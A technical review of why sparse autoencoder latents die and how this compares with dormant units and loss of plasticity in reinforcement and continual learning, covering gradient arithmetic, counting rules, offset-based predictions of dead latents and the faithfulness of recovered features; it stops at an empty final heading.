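# Dead latents in sparse autoencoders and dormant units in networks that lose plasticity: causes, remedies and the faithfulness of recovered features

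## Two kinds of silent unit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Its single hidden layer may have millions of units, called latents. By design, nearly all of them output zero on any one input. Dead latents output zero on every input in a large sample, and in a big SAE they can outnumber the live ones.

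A problem that looks similar occurs in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, and in continual learning, in which one network trains on a long series of tasks. In both fields, hidden units become silent as training goes on, and the network gets worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity and have studied its causes and remedies for years. It is unclear how much of that work applies to SAEs.

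### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most of these numbers stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

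One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) described and demonstrated in small networks. If a model represents each meaningful property, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations, a space of d dimensions has room for only d features at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes some interference, because an active feature then looks like slight activity in the features it overlaps with. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored more, with some overlap,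 when they were rare.

If real models do this too, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very long list, and the job is to find the list. An SAE attempts it in two steps. First comes an encoder. For an activation x, latent i has weights wᵢ and a bias bᵢ, and computes a pre-activation

pᵢ = wᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ

where c is a learned vector that the SAE subtracts from every input and adds back at the end. An activation function σ turns this into the latent's output, zᵢ = σ(pᵢ). Then a decoder, which holds one direction dᵢ per latent, rebuilds the activation:

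x̂ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

The directions dᵢ together make up the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 units. In the basic design, training lowers the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the total output, and it pushes most outputs to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that shrinking the outputs and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate would lower the penalty without changing anything else. People who train SAEs this way therefore typically hold every dᵢ at length one.

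Three activation functions are common:

- ReLU outputs p when p is positive and zero otherwise, and relies on the penalty for sparsity.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU, the choice of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, outputs p when p exceeds a learned threshold θ and zero otherwise, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

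These losses don't require every latent to be used. Bricken and colleagues had noticed that some latents stopped firing partway through training. The scale of the problem became clear in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. The largest SAE had 33,554,432 latents. About 65% of them never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million alive. In the SAE with 4 million latents, 35% were dead, and in the one with 1 million, only 2%. Going from the middle size to the largest therefore multiplied the latents by eight but the live latents by little more than four. Compute grows in proportion to the number of latents, so roughly two thirds of the compute in each training step went to latents that were dead by the end.

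The share of latents that die depends on more than the SAE's size. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but only 7% died when they used two countermeasures to train a 16-million-latent SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4. The share also depends on the model under study. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. They found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, an early language model, and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. They attribute the difference to the offset, the distance of the average activation from zero relative to the spread around it. They also warn that when most latents are dead, the remaining ones have to represent what the dead ones would have, which can bring back the superposition that the SAE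 was supposed to undo.

### Loss of plasticity

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of plasticity as the state in which a network, after some training, can no longer learn new information as well as a freshly initialised network of the same design. This definition separates loss of plasticity from forgetting, because a network may still do well on everything it learned earlier but be bad at learning something new.

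Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested this on a long series of two-way tasks, made by pairing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks do not get harder, so a lasting fall in the score means the network is learning less well. On early tasks the networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task they scored close to the level of a linear network, which has no nonlinear units, and at some learning rates they scored below it. In an earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), the same group reported a fall from 89% to 77%.

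Their reinforcement-learning example is a simulated ant-like robot that learns to walk forwards with PPO, a widely used training method. Its average score rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Most of the network's units went dormant during the run, producing little or no output. The ant's body and the floor stayed the same in this version of the experiment, but the data it learned from changed as its behaviour changed.

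The severity of plasticity loss depends partly on the benchmark. Liu and Mou (2026) found in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that networks lost much less plasticity when each task blended gradually into the next. Tests with abrupt switches may therefore exaggerate the problem. Silent units are only one symptom. Joudaki and colleagues also list weights that keep growing and a drop in effective rank, meaning that a layer's outputs vary in fewer directions.

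### Why a silent unit stays silent

The two fields do share one piece of arithmetic. Take any hidden unit with input x, incoming weights w and bias b. Its pre-activation is p = w · x + b and its output is h = σ(p). Gradient descent changes w in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to w, and the chain rule splits that derivative into three factors:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · σ′(p) · x

The first factor is how much a small change in the unit's output changes the loss. The second is the slope of the activation function at p, and the third is the input. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when p is positive and 0 when p is negative. So an input that makes p negative contributes nothing to the gradient, even if changing the unit's output would reduce the loss. If p is negative on every input, the gradient is zero and w does not change. The bias does not change either, because its gradient is the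 same product without the input. Joudaki and colleagues prove more generally that when the slope is zero on every input a unit receives, gradient descent leaves the unit's incoming weights fixed on any batch of data.

Applied to an SAE with the L1 penalty, the formula becomes

∂L/∂wᵢ = [λ − 2 dᵢ · (x − x̂)] · σ′(pᵢ) · (x − c)

Here x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If that part points along dᵢ strongly enough, the bracket is negative, and gradient descent would raise the latent's output on that input. But for a dead latent σ′(pᵢ) is zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. A dead latent can therefore have exactly the direction that the dictionary lacks and still never switch on. Its decoder direction cannot improve either, because the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to dᵢ is −2zᵢ(x − x̂), and zᵢ is zero.

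TopK passes gradient only through the k latents with the largest pre-activations on each input, so, as Simon and colleagues note, a latent with a positive pre-activation can also be dead if k others are always larger. JumpReLU cuts off the gradient to the encoder below the threshold θ. The method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives the threshold itself an approximate gradient, but only from pre-activations inside a narrow window around θ. A latent whose pre-activations always fall below that window gets no gradient from this method.

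None of this explains how a unit went silent, and a silent unit can still recover. A dormant unit that fires occasionally still receives some gradient. Even for a fully dead latent, pᵢ depends on c as well as on wᵢ, and the live latents keep changing c, which can make the dead latent fire again. In a deeper network, the earlier layers can also revive a unit by changing its input. Optimisers that average over past gradients may also keep changing the weights for a while after the gradient becomes zero.

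### Where the comparison may break down

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its data come from a frozen model and its target is its own input, so neither changes while it trains. Templeton and colleagues made a single pass through their data, with no second task. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent's data and targets both change during training. The data depend on how the agent currently behaves, and the targets in the agents they studied include the network's own changing estimates of future reward.

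They found evidence that moving targets cause most of the dormancy. In an image classifier, the number of dormant units fell over training when the labels stayed fixed, and jumped whenever the researchers shuffled the labels. Moving targets cannot be the only cause, however, because two thirds of an SAE's latents can die even though its target never moves. At least one influence seems common to both settings. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, found that a larger offset left fewer units alive in game-playing agents, in image classifiers and in SAEs on GPT-2, although the evidence comes from small networks and only three games.

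An SAE latent may also be inactive for a very long time just because its feature is rare, whereas a unit that inactive in an ordinary network would already look dormant. In the 34-million-latent SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, or less than one in 100,000. It therefore takes a large sample to tell a rare latent from a dead one.

An agent can still perform well with many silent units, and it is judged by its score. Norton reports agents that reached expert scores in the video game Pong with only 3 to 8 live units out of 64 in their first trained layer, although they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with a fully trained network to reach an average score of zero. With an SAE, the latents themselves are the product, as Gao and colleagues stress, and the reconstruction is mainly a means of finding them, so a dead latent is a missing dictionary entry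 even when the reconstruction looks fine.

### Two senses of faithfulness

A dictionary with no dead latents can still be poor if it is unfaithful to the model. Faithfulness here means that the latents recover features the model has and uses, and that the reconstruction preserves what the model computes, so that the model behaves much as before when x̂ replaces x.

Preservation is the easier of the two to measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions fell to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older scale, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) call preservation "predictive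 faithfulness" and use the patched model's loss to derive an upper bound on the original model's loss. They deliberately leave aside whether any single latent makes sense to a person.

Recovery is harder to check because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Bricken and colleagues worried that a method stronger than an SAE might extract features that are present in the activations but that the model itself cannot access. They preferred an SAE partly because its encoder resembles a layer of the model and so should have a similar ability to extract features.

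A low reconstruction error guarantees neither part, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues use "faithful" to mean only accurate reconstruction. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, one active at a time, could assign a latent to every point in the space and reconstruct everything perfectly without finding any structure. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) argues that a feature's effect on the error may be a poor guide to its importance for the model's performance, so an SAE may use up latents on features that hardly matter.

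Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover the true features of artificial data when those features are known. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, made some far rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents each. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common ones. Similarly, reviving dead latents may improve reconstruction even when the revived latents match nothing in the model.

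## Counting dead and dormant units

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample of inputs. Researchers in reinforcement learning instead mostly count units whose output is small on average. These measures can give very different counts for the same network.

### Silence in a window of tokens

Gao and colleagues adopted the rule that Templeton and colleagues had used: a latent is dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction q of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent through N tokens is

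(1 − q)ᴺ ≈ e^(−qN)

For a latent that fires once per 5 million tokens, qN is 2 in a window of 10 million, and the chance is e⁻², or 13.5%. About one in seven such latents would look dead with nothing wrong with it. Other rates and windows give very different results:

| Latent fires on one token in | Silent through 400,000 tokens | Silent through 10 million | Silent through 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
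| 100,000 | 1.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 million | 67% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 5 million | 92% | 13.5% | under 0.01% |
| 20 million | 98% | 61% | 0.7% |

If a latent does not fire in 10 million tokens, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only firing rates above about one in 3.3 million. Even this bound is optimistic, because a rare feature tends to occur in bunches, for instance many times in one document about an obscure topic and then not at all for a long while. This makes a long silence more likely than the formula predicts.

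During training, a latent counts as dead if it has not fired in the most recent 10 million tokens. At any moment, this includes about 13.5% of the latents that fire on average once per 5 million tokens, and the set partly changes as training continues. A remedy that overwrites dead latents at every check would destroy some useful, rarely firing latents each time.

Other studies use different windows. Norton counted an SAE latent as dead if it was silent on 400,000 held-out tokens, which is enough for comparing SAEs but would count most latents that fire once per million tokens as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, uses its evaluation set. Its rarest features have a base firing probability of 1 in 2,000, so it needs far less data than a count on a language model would. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trained TopK SAEs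 on embeddings of research abstracts, uses the last pass through the training data. Dead latents appeared only in its SAEs with k = 16, and in those trained on astronomy abstracts they had all gone by the end of training, so a count taken halfway through would have given a different result.

### The ultra-low-frequency cluster

A count of dead latents also misses latents that fire very rarely. These can be found with a histogram of the logarithm of each latent's firing frequency, the fraction of tokens on which it fires. Latents that never fired need a separate bar because zero has no logarithm. When Bricken and colleagues plotted this histogram for very wide SAEs, most latents fell into a separate cluster at extremely low frequencies and had no obvious meaning.

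Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work in 2023 and found the same cluster. About 60% of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. None was completely dead, so counting dead latents would have revealed no problem with his SAE. But removing all of these rarely firing latents lowered its reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

The encoder weights of nearly all the latents in the cluster pointed the same way, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average direction (1 means identical directions). On one input, 95% of the cluster fired together. The decoder directions looked random. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, had a cluster with almost the same encoder direction, which suggested that the direction came from the language model. When Nanda trained a new SAE with its encoder weights forced to stay at right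 angles to that direction, it formed another cluster around a different direction.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan attributed the direction to a small number of units in the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The encoder receives x − c, the activation minus a learned vector. If unit j is always close to zero, component j of the encoder's input is nearly constant at −cⱼ. When a latent fires and a smaller output would reduce the loss, gradient descent subtracts a multiple of x − c from the latent's weights, which pushes weight j in the direction of cⱼ. Multiplied by the input −cⱼ, this change lowers the pre-activation on every token, just as a more negative bias would. The vector c is the same for all latents, so their weights all move in the same direction.

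Ordinary latents have similar weights on these weakly active units, but they also have large weights on other units, where the latents in the cluster have weights close to zero. The three researchers hypothesize that the latents in the cluster never found a useful decoder direction, and that each time one fired, the gradient pushed its output down until little remained except the shared component. They blame the L1 penalty for killing the latents too early.

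Anthropic presented this explanation as preliminary, and it leaves at least one observation unexplained. Late in Nanda's training run, the rarest latents began to fire more often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were steadily dying. The explanation does account for their shared direction, which can be used as a simple check. If many rare latents have nearly parallel encoder weights, they are probably failures, because a rare latent that represents a real feature should have its own direction.

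### ReDo's dormancy score

Sokar and colleagues designed their measure for ReDo, a method that periodically gives dormant units new weights. In a layer of H units, the score of unit i is

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|]

where hᵢ(x) is the unit's output on input x and E is the average over a sample of inputs. A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. With τ = 0, this means a unit that was silent on the whole sample. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to study how dormancy develops, but τ = 0.1 in most of their tests of ReDo, because agents did better with it than with 0 or 0.025.

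The paper states that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under its formula they average 1 and so sum to H, the number of units in the layer. This matters when choosing a threshold, because if the scores did sum to 1, at most nine units in a layer could exceed 0.1.

The positive thresholds do not suit SAEs. In a TopK dictionary of 32,768 latents with 64 active on each token, a latent might fire on only one token in 100,000 but as strongly as any other when it does. If m is the usual output of an active latent, this latent's average output is 0.00001m, while the average over the whole layer is 64m/32,768, or about 0.00195m. Its score is the ratio of the two, about 0.005, which is well below both 0.025 and 0.1, so ReDo would reinitialise it. Yet it fires about 100 times in 10 million tokens and may well represent a real, rare feature.

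For latents of ordinary strength, the score is qH/L0, where L0 is the average number of active latents. In this dictionary, τ = 0.1 therefore counts such a latent as dormant if it fires on fewer than about one token in 5,000. The same latent would score about 1.1 in an SAE with 33,554,432 latents and 300 active, because the average latent there fires much less often. Dead latents also distort the score by lowering the layer's average. When 65% of a layer is dead, the remaining latents have an average score of 2.9. These effects make scores hard to compare between dictionaries.

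Counts in reinforcement learning are not always comparable either. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) credits Sokar and colleagues for its measure, but uses an absolute cut-off such as 0.00001 without dividing by the layer's average. *Plasticine* (2025) describes the fraction of active units, the share of units with a positive output on a given input, as a widely used measure of plasticity. This fraction would be 0.2% by design on the SAE above.

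Norton used two main rules to count live units. Under the 0.01 rule, a unit is alive if its average output exceeds 0.01. Under the 1 percent rule, it is alive if its pre-activation is positive on at least 1% of inputs. The two rules gave the same count of live units in 48 of 54 runs on the video game Breakout, and differed by at most 10 units out of 64 in the others. But the choice of rule can reverse a comparison. The first trained layer of Norton's Breakout agents lost a larger share of its units than the second under 12 of the 15 rules he compared, and a smaller share when the cut-off on average output was 0.3 or 1.0. Neither of his main rules would work for a TopK SAE. With 64 latents active per token, at most 6,400 of 32,768 can fire on 1% or more of tokens, so the 1 percent rule would count at least 80% of the latents as dead, even in a perfect dictionary.

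### A score based on gradients

A unit with a small output may still be learning, and one with a large output may have stopped. For this reason Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, replaced each unit's output with the gradient it receives:

Gᵢ = E|gᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σₖ E|gₖ(x)|]

Here gᵢ(x) is the gradient that reaches unit i on input x. A unit is inactive if Gᵢ is at most τ, which is 0.01 in some experiments and 0 in others.

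Liu and colleagues argue that a unit's output is a poor guide to whether it is inactive in newer network designs. Where several branches of a network merge, the combined output doesn't show what each branch's units contribute. A leaky ReLU unit can keep learning when its pre-activation is negative, because the slope there is small but not zero. Normalisation layers rescale outputs across a whole layer, so a unit's output depends partly on the other units. In a network with branches and normalisation that was learning to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo's output-based score missed units that received little gradient and marked many that received a lot. When Liu and colleagues removed the units that their own score had marked as inactive, performance barely fell.

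They also followed 1,000 units that scored below 0.0095 early in training, and none rose back above that level. This is useful evidence about agents, but it comes from a network trained without any attempt to repair it.

In a plain ReLU network, a unit with a dormancy score of zero provably also has a gradient score of zero. The proof uses the gradient with respect to the pre-activation, so implementations of the gradient score should too. The gradient with respect to the unit's output may be nonzero because it excludes the slope of the activation function, which is zero in a dead unit and prevents it from learning.

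The change is less useful for an SAE because an SAE has no merging branches. A ReLU or TopK latent receives gradient only on tokens where it fires. If the rare latent in the example above receives a gradient of ordinary size when it fires, its gradient score is again about 0.005.

### Dead units as a guide to plasticity

Some studies find that dead units accumulate as networks lose plasticity. In experiments by Dohare and colleagues, up to 25% of units died over 800 tasks at one of the learning rates they tried. Methods that kept units alive greatly reduced the loss of plasticity, and the researchers concluded that dead units are one of its causes. Joudaki and colleagues saw the share of dead or duplicate units rise while training accuracy fell in four kinds of network. Because that share includes duplicate units, which have learned the same thing as one another, the result is not evidence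 about dead units alone.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, tested the link more stringently. They trained 128 agents on simple tasks made from image datasets, each using a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. Every 5,000 steps, they paused training, copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to fit a randomly generated function. A lower remaining error meant that the network still had more plasticity. They also recorded the size and rank of each network's weights, the rank of its features and the sparsity of its activations.

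Lyle and colleagues reasoned that if one of these statistics explained plasticity, its correlation with plasticity should have the same sign in every setting. The correlations were weak, and each statistic's correlation was positive in some tasks and negative in others. For sparsity, the sign depended on the task's reward structure. They also found that networks often lost plasticity without having saturated units, which are units stuck where the activation function is flat.

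A correlation that changes sign does not prove that dead units are harmless, because other causes may hide their effect in some tasks. A network made up mostly of dead units cannot be trained, as later work by the same group, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), acknowledges. A count of dead units misses what that paper calls "zombie units", which have become effectively linear. These units still pass gradients, but too many of them reduce the range of functions that a network can represent. The paper also found that the number of dead units jumped right after a change of task and that some of them then recovered, so the count depends on when it is taken.

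Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, trained networks on 1,280 images of handwritten digits and shuffled the labels from time to time. Networks with ReLU and with leaky ReLU both lost plasticity. A leaky ReLU never has a slope of zero, so dead units cannot fully explain the loss. They tested dormancy and other proposed explanations, and none fitted every activation function. They propose instead that networks lose plasticity because the training objective loses curvature.

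How much dormant units matter also depends on whether the question is about present performance or future learning. Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units from agents during training, and the agents' scores did not change, so those units were contributing nothing at the time. In another test, a network with many dormant units was worse than a fresh one at learning to imitate a good agent. That fits the idea that dormancy hampers learning, but the trained network differed from the fresh one in many other ways.

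### Live units and game scores

Norton's agents are some of the clearest examples of high scores with few live units. Each agent processes the game's screen with an encoder, the first layers of the network, which keeps its random starting weights. One of the Pong agents that reached expert scores with few live units had only three, and finished at +18.8 out of a maximum of +21. In Breakout, three agents with between 20 and 23 live units scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for an agent whose encoder had been trained. All of them needed very long training.

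Norton used what he calls the silencing check to test whether the units counted as alive are the ones an agent uses. He set the outputs of some units in a trained agent to zero and let it play again. Silencing the live units should lower the score to a level fixed in advance, while silencing the dead ones should leave it about the same. The check passed in the first Breakout experiments and barely passed in Space Invaders. It failed in three other experiments, and Norton did not run it on his newer Pong agents. Where the check failed or was not run, nobody has shown that the count identifies the units that matter for play. The counts call for caution partly because both of his rules can classify a unit as dead even if it still gives a small output on some screens.

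An earlier study by Norton used the number of live units to measure a game's complexity. By the 0.01 rule, 1 to 11 units stayed alive in Pong, 15 to 21 in Breakout and 35 to 44 in Space Invaders. He has since withdrawn that interpretation. When he subtracted the average screen from every Pong screen, which reduces the offset but leaves the game the same, 59 to 63 units stayed alive under the 1 percent rule, compared with 3 to 6 on the original screens. In image classifiers, task difficulty did affect the count, but the direction depended on the output layer. Harder tasks left fewer units alive with one kind of output layer, while with another, going from two classes to 32 raised the median from 10 live units to 50.

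More live units did not always bring better play either. When Norton divided the learning rate of the first trained layer by 49 in Breakout, 36 to 46 units stayed alive, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate. These agents scored lower, on average over the run, than every agent trained at the usual rate. The experiment does not show that the extra units were useless, because the smaller learning rate may itself have slowed learning and Norton did not run the silencing check here.

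In some of Norton's experiments, however, the number of live units was related to performance. Five Pong agents with only one or two live units never got their scores above zero, although their training setup differed in other respects. In 420 small networks that classified handwritten digits, the number of live units predicted the error better than layer width did. Norton treats a low count as a reason to check the offset and the learning rate. He recommends reporting the counting rule, the inputs, the point in training and the offset with any published count. For an SAE, it would make sense to add the dictionary size and L0.

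### Dead latents as a measure of the studied network

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained SAEs on deep Q-networks that had learned a simple task, and used the number of dead latents to learn about the networks themselves. Many latents never fired. The networks that performed best tended to give SAEs with a consistent number of dead latents. DuPlessie suggests that the number of live latents may be close to the "true" number of features the task requires, in which case the dead ones are surplus.

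If so, a dead latent would not be a missing dictionary entry, and reviving it would add nothing. But this result comes from one toy task, and the count also depends on things unrelated to the number of features, such as the offset that Simon and colleagues studied. Networks that play equally well might have similar offsets, which alone could produce similar counts.

Widening the SAE would be a fairer test of whether the live latents match a fixed set of features. If they do, their number should level off while the number of dead ones keeps growing. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of live latents was still rising at the largest size. A language model may have far more features than any of those SAEs could hold, and the number of live latents might level off at a much smaller width for a network that has learned one simple task.

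## Latents that are dead before training begins

Most of the counts above come from networks that had already trained for some time, but a latent can be dead before the first training step, while its weights are still random. Simon and colleagues showed that the number of such latents depends largely on the average activation of the model being studied, and derived formulas to predict it. In the worst cases they measured, about 99% of an SAE's latents started out dead.

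### A constant shift and a varying signal

Suppose that c and the encoder biases all start at zero. The pre-activation of latent i is then wᵢ · x. If μ is the average activation, this splits into two parts:

pᵢ = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The shift, wᵢ · μ, is the same for every input, while the signal, wᵢ · (x − μ), varies with the input. A latent responds to what an input contains only if its signal is large enough relative to its shift.

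Simon and colleagues give an example in which one component of every activation is about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of +0.01 on the large component shifts a latent's pre-activation by +10, and a weight of −0.01 shifts it by −10. Each latent's weight vector wᵢ has length one, so the signal from the other components has a standard deviation of only about 1. The latent with the positive weight therefore fires on every input, and the one with the negative weight never fires.

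Real models have components like this. In AlphaFold3 and in ESM3, another protein model, a handful of components are large and nearly constant on every input. The offset measures their combined effect:

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ is the vector of the components' standard deviations. μ affects γ only through its length, so one component with a mean of 1,000 gives the same γ as ten components with means of about 316.

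### Predicting the share of dead latents

The derivation assumes that each encoder row starts as a random unit vector. In d dimensions, the dot product of such a row with a fixed vector is roughly normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by √d. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. By the same argument, the signals have a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.

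The next step is to work out how large a signal can get. Over N independent inputs, the largest one is usually about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. It changes little with the sample, from 3.72 for 10,000 inputs to 4.75 for a million. A latent is "dead by ReLU" if even its largest signal cannot lift its pre-activation above zero:

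wᵢ · μ < −C ‖σ‖/√d

Dividing both sides by ‖μ‖/√d turns the left side into a standard normal variable and the right side into −C/γ. The share of latents that start out dead is therefore

P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the same formula applies to AlphaFold3, which has 384 dimensions, and to the genome model Evo1, which has 4,096.

In a TopK SAE with n latents, a latent also has to be among the k largest on at least one input. When γ is large, the shifts differ far more between latents than the signals vary, so nearly the same k latents rank highest every time. The value to beat is then roughly the k-th largest shift, which lies t_k standard deviations above zero, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Using this value in place of zero gives

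P(dead by TopK) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This share includes the latents whose pre-activations are always negative. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 8, C/γ is 0.53, so the formulas give Φ(−0.53), or 30%, for ReLU and Φ(1.89), or 97%, for TopK. The same calculation for other offsets gives:

| Offset γ | Dead in a ReLU SAE | Dead in a TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0001% | 1% (rough) |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
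| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

A middle layer of ESM3 typically has an offset of 8, and AlphaFold3 has an offset of about 15. With ReLU, the share of dead latents never exceeds half, because a random direction is as likely to point towards μ as away from it. The TopK formula is accurate only when γ is above about 3. At smaller offsets, the signals also affect which latents rank highest, so the activation a latent needs to be in the top k changes from input to input.

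Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on simulated activations. The share of dead latents rose steadily with γ, following the same curve whether they changed the mean or the spread. They then measured 454 model-layer combinations from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK, with no parameters fitted to the data.

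A rank correlation shows only that the order is about right, but some of the predicted levels match too. At γ ≈ 15, where the TopK formula gives 98.4%, autoencoders on AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both started with about 98% of latents dead. On some layers of ESM3 and its predecessor ESM2, the ReLU formula predicted too many dead latents because the signals were not normally distributed. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution, which was enough to activate latents that the formula counts as dead. The ReLU formula is therefore best treated as an upper bound on the share of dead latents.

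These counts use 100,000 inputs, which would be far too few to find rare latents in a trained language-model SAE. But Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead latents in their SAEs levelled off at about that sample size.

### How latents recover, and why it takes so long

A latent that starts dead gets no gradient, so only changes elsewhere in the SAE can revive it. Simon and colleagues studied this in SAEs with 100 latents, trained on simulated activations with an adjustable offset. At γ = 20, latents that had positive pre-activations but never ranked in the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps. Latents whose pre-activations were always negative recovered much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. When they froze c, the outranked latents recovered almost as before, but the always-negative ones never recovered.

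The outranked latents recover because the outputs of the highest-ranked ones fall. Early in training, the latents most closely aligned with μ fire on every input and learn to reconstruct the mean. Their decoder directions have length one, so their outputs have to grow in proportion to the length of μ. Once these latents have captured the mean, their outputs fall again. This lowers the value needed to reach the top k, so other latents start to fire.

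The same fall pushes some latents below zero on every input, which Simon and colleagues call collateral death. Collateral death was negligible at γ = 8. At γ = 20, one latent became dead by ReLU for every two that recovered from being outranked, and at γ = 30 about as many became dead by ReLU as recovered. The total number of dead latents can therefore stay flat while many latents die and many others recover. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of outranked latents fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. The extra loss AuxK prevents most collateral death up to about γ = 20, but does not help c learn the mean faster.

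Latents whose pre-activations are negative on every input depend on changes in c to revive. As c moves towards μ, the shift in wᵢ · (x − c) shrinks, and eventually an input can make the latent fire. In the simulations, c covered 99% of the distance to μ within about 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. At γ = 20 it had covered about 90% after 2 million steps. At γ = 30 and above it had covered only 50% to 70%, and between 75% and 90% of the latents were still dead.

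One reason is that a weight multiplies the input, so a small change in the weight has a large effect when μ is long, whereas a change in the bias c has the same effect however long μ is. Simon and colleagues confirmed this with an optimiser that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. The latents captured the mean within a few thousand steps at every length of μ tested. After a million steps, c had covered only about 60% of the distance when μ had length 10, and had barely moved when μ had length 200.

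The other reason is that the latents learn to reconstruct the mean, which c would otherwise do. This leaves little error to push c in a consistent direction. When the researchers froze everything except c at γ = 20, it covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it covered only 87% after a million steps.

The time to recovery therefore depends on the length of μ as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and the ESM3 layer have nearly the same γ, and both started with 98% of latents dead, but the length of μ is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

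Dividing every activation by the same constant leaves γ unchanged, so it would not prevent any latent from starting dead, but it would reduce how far c has to move. Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate for c should in theory grow in proportion to the length of the inputs, but they found that this made little difference in practice, perhaps because they started c at the centre of the data, so it did not have far to move.

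### The same cause in game-playing agents

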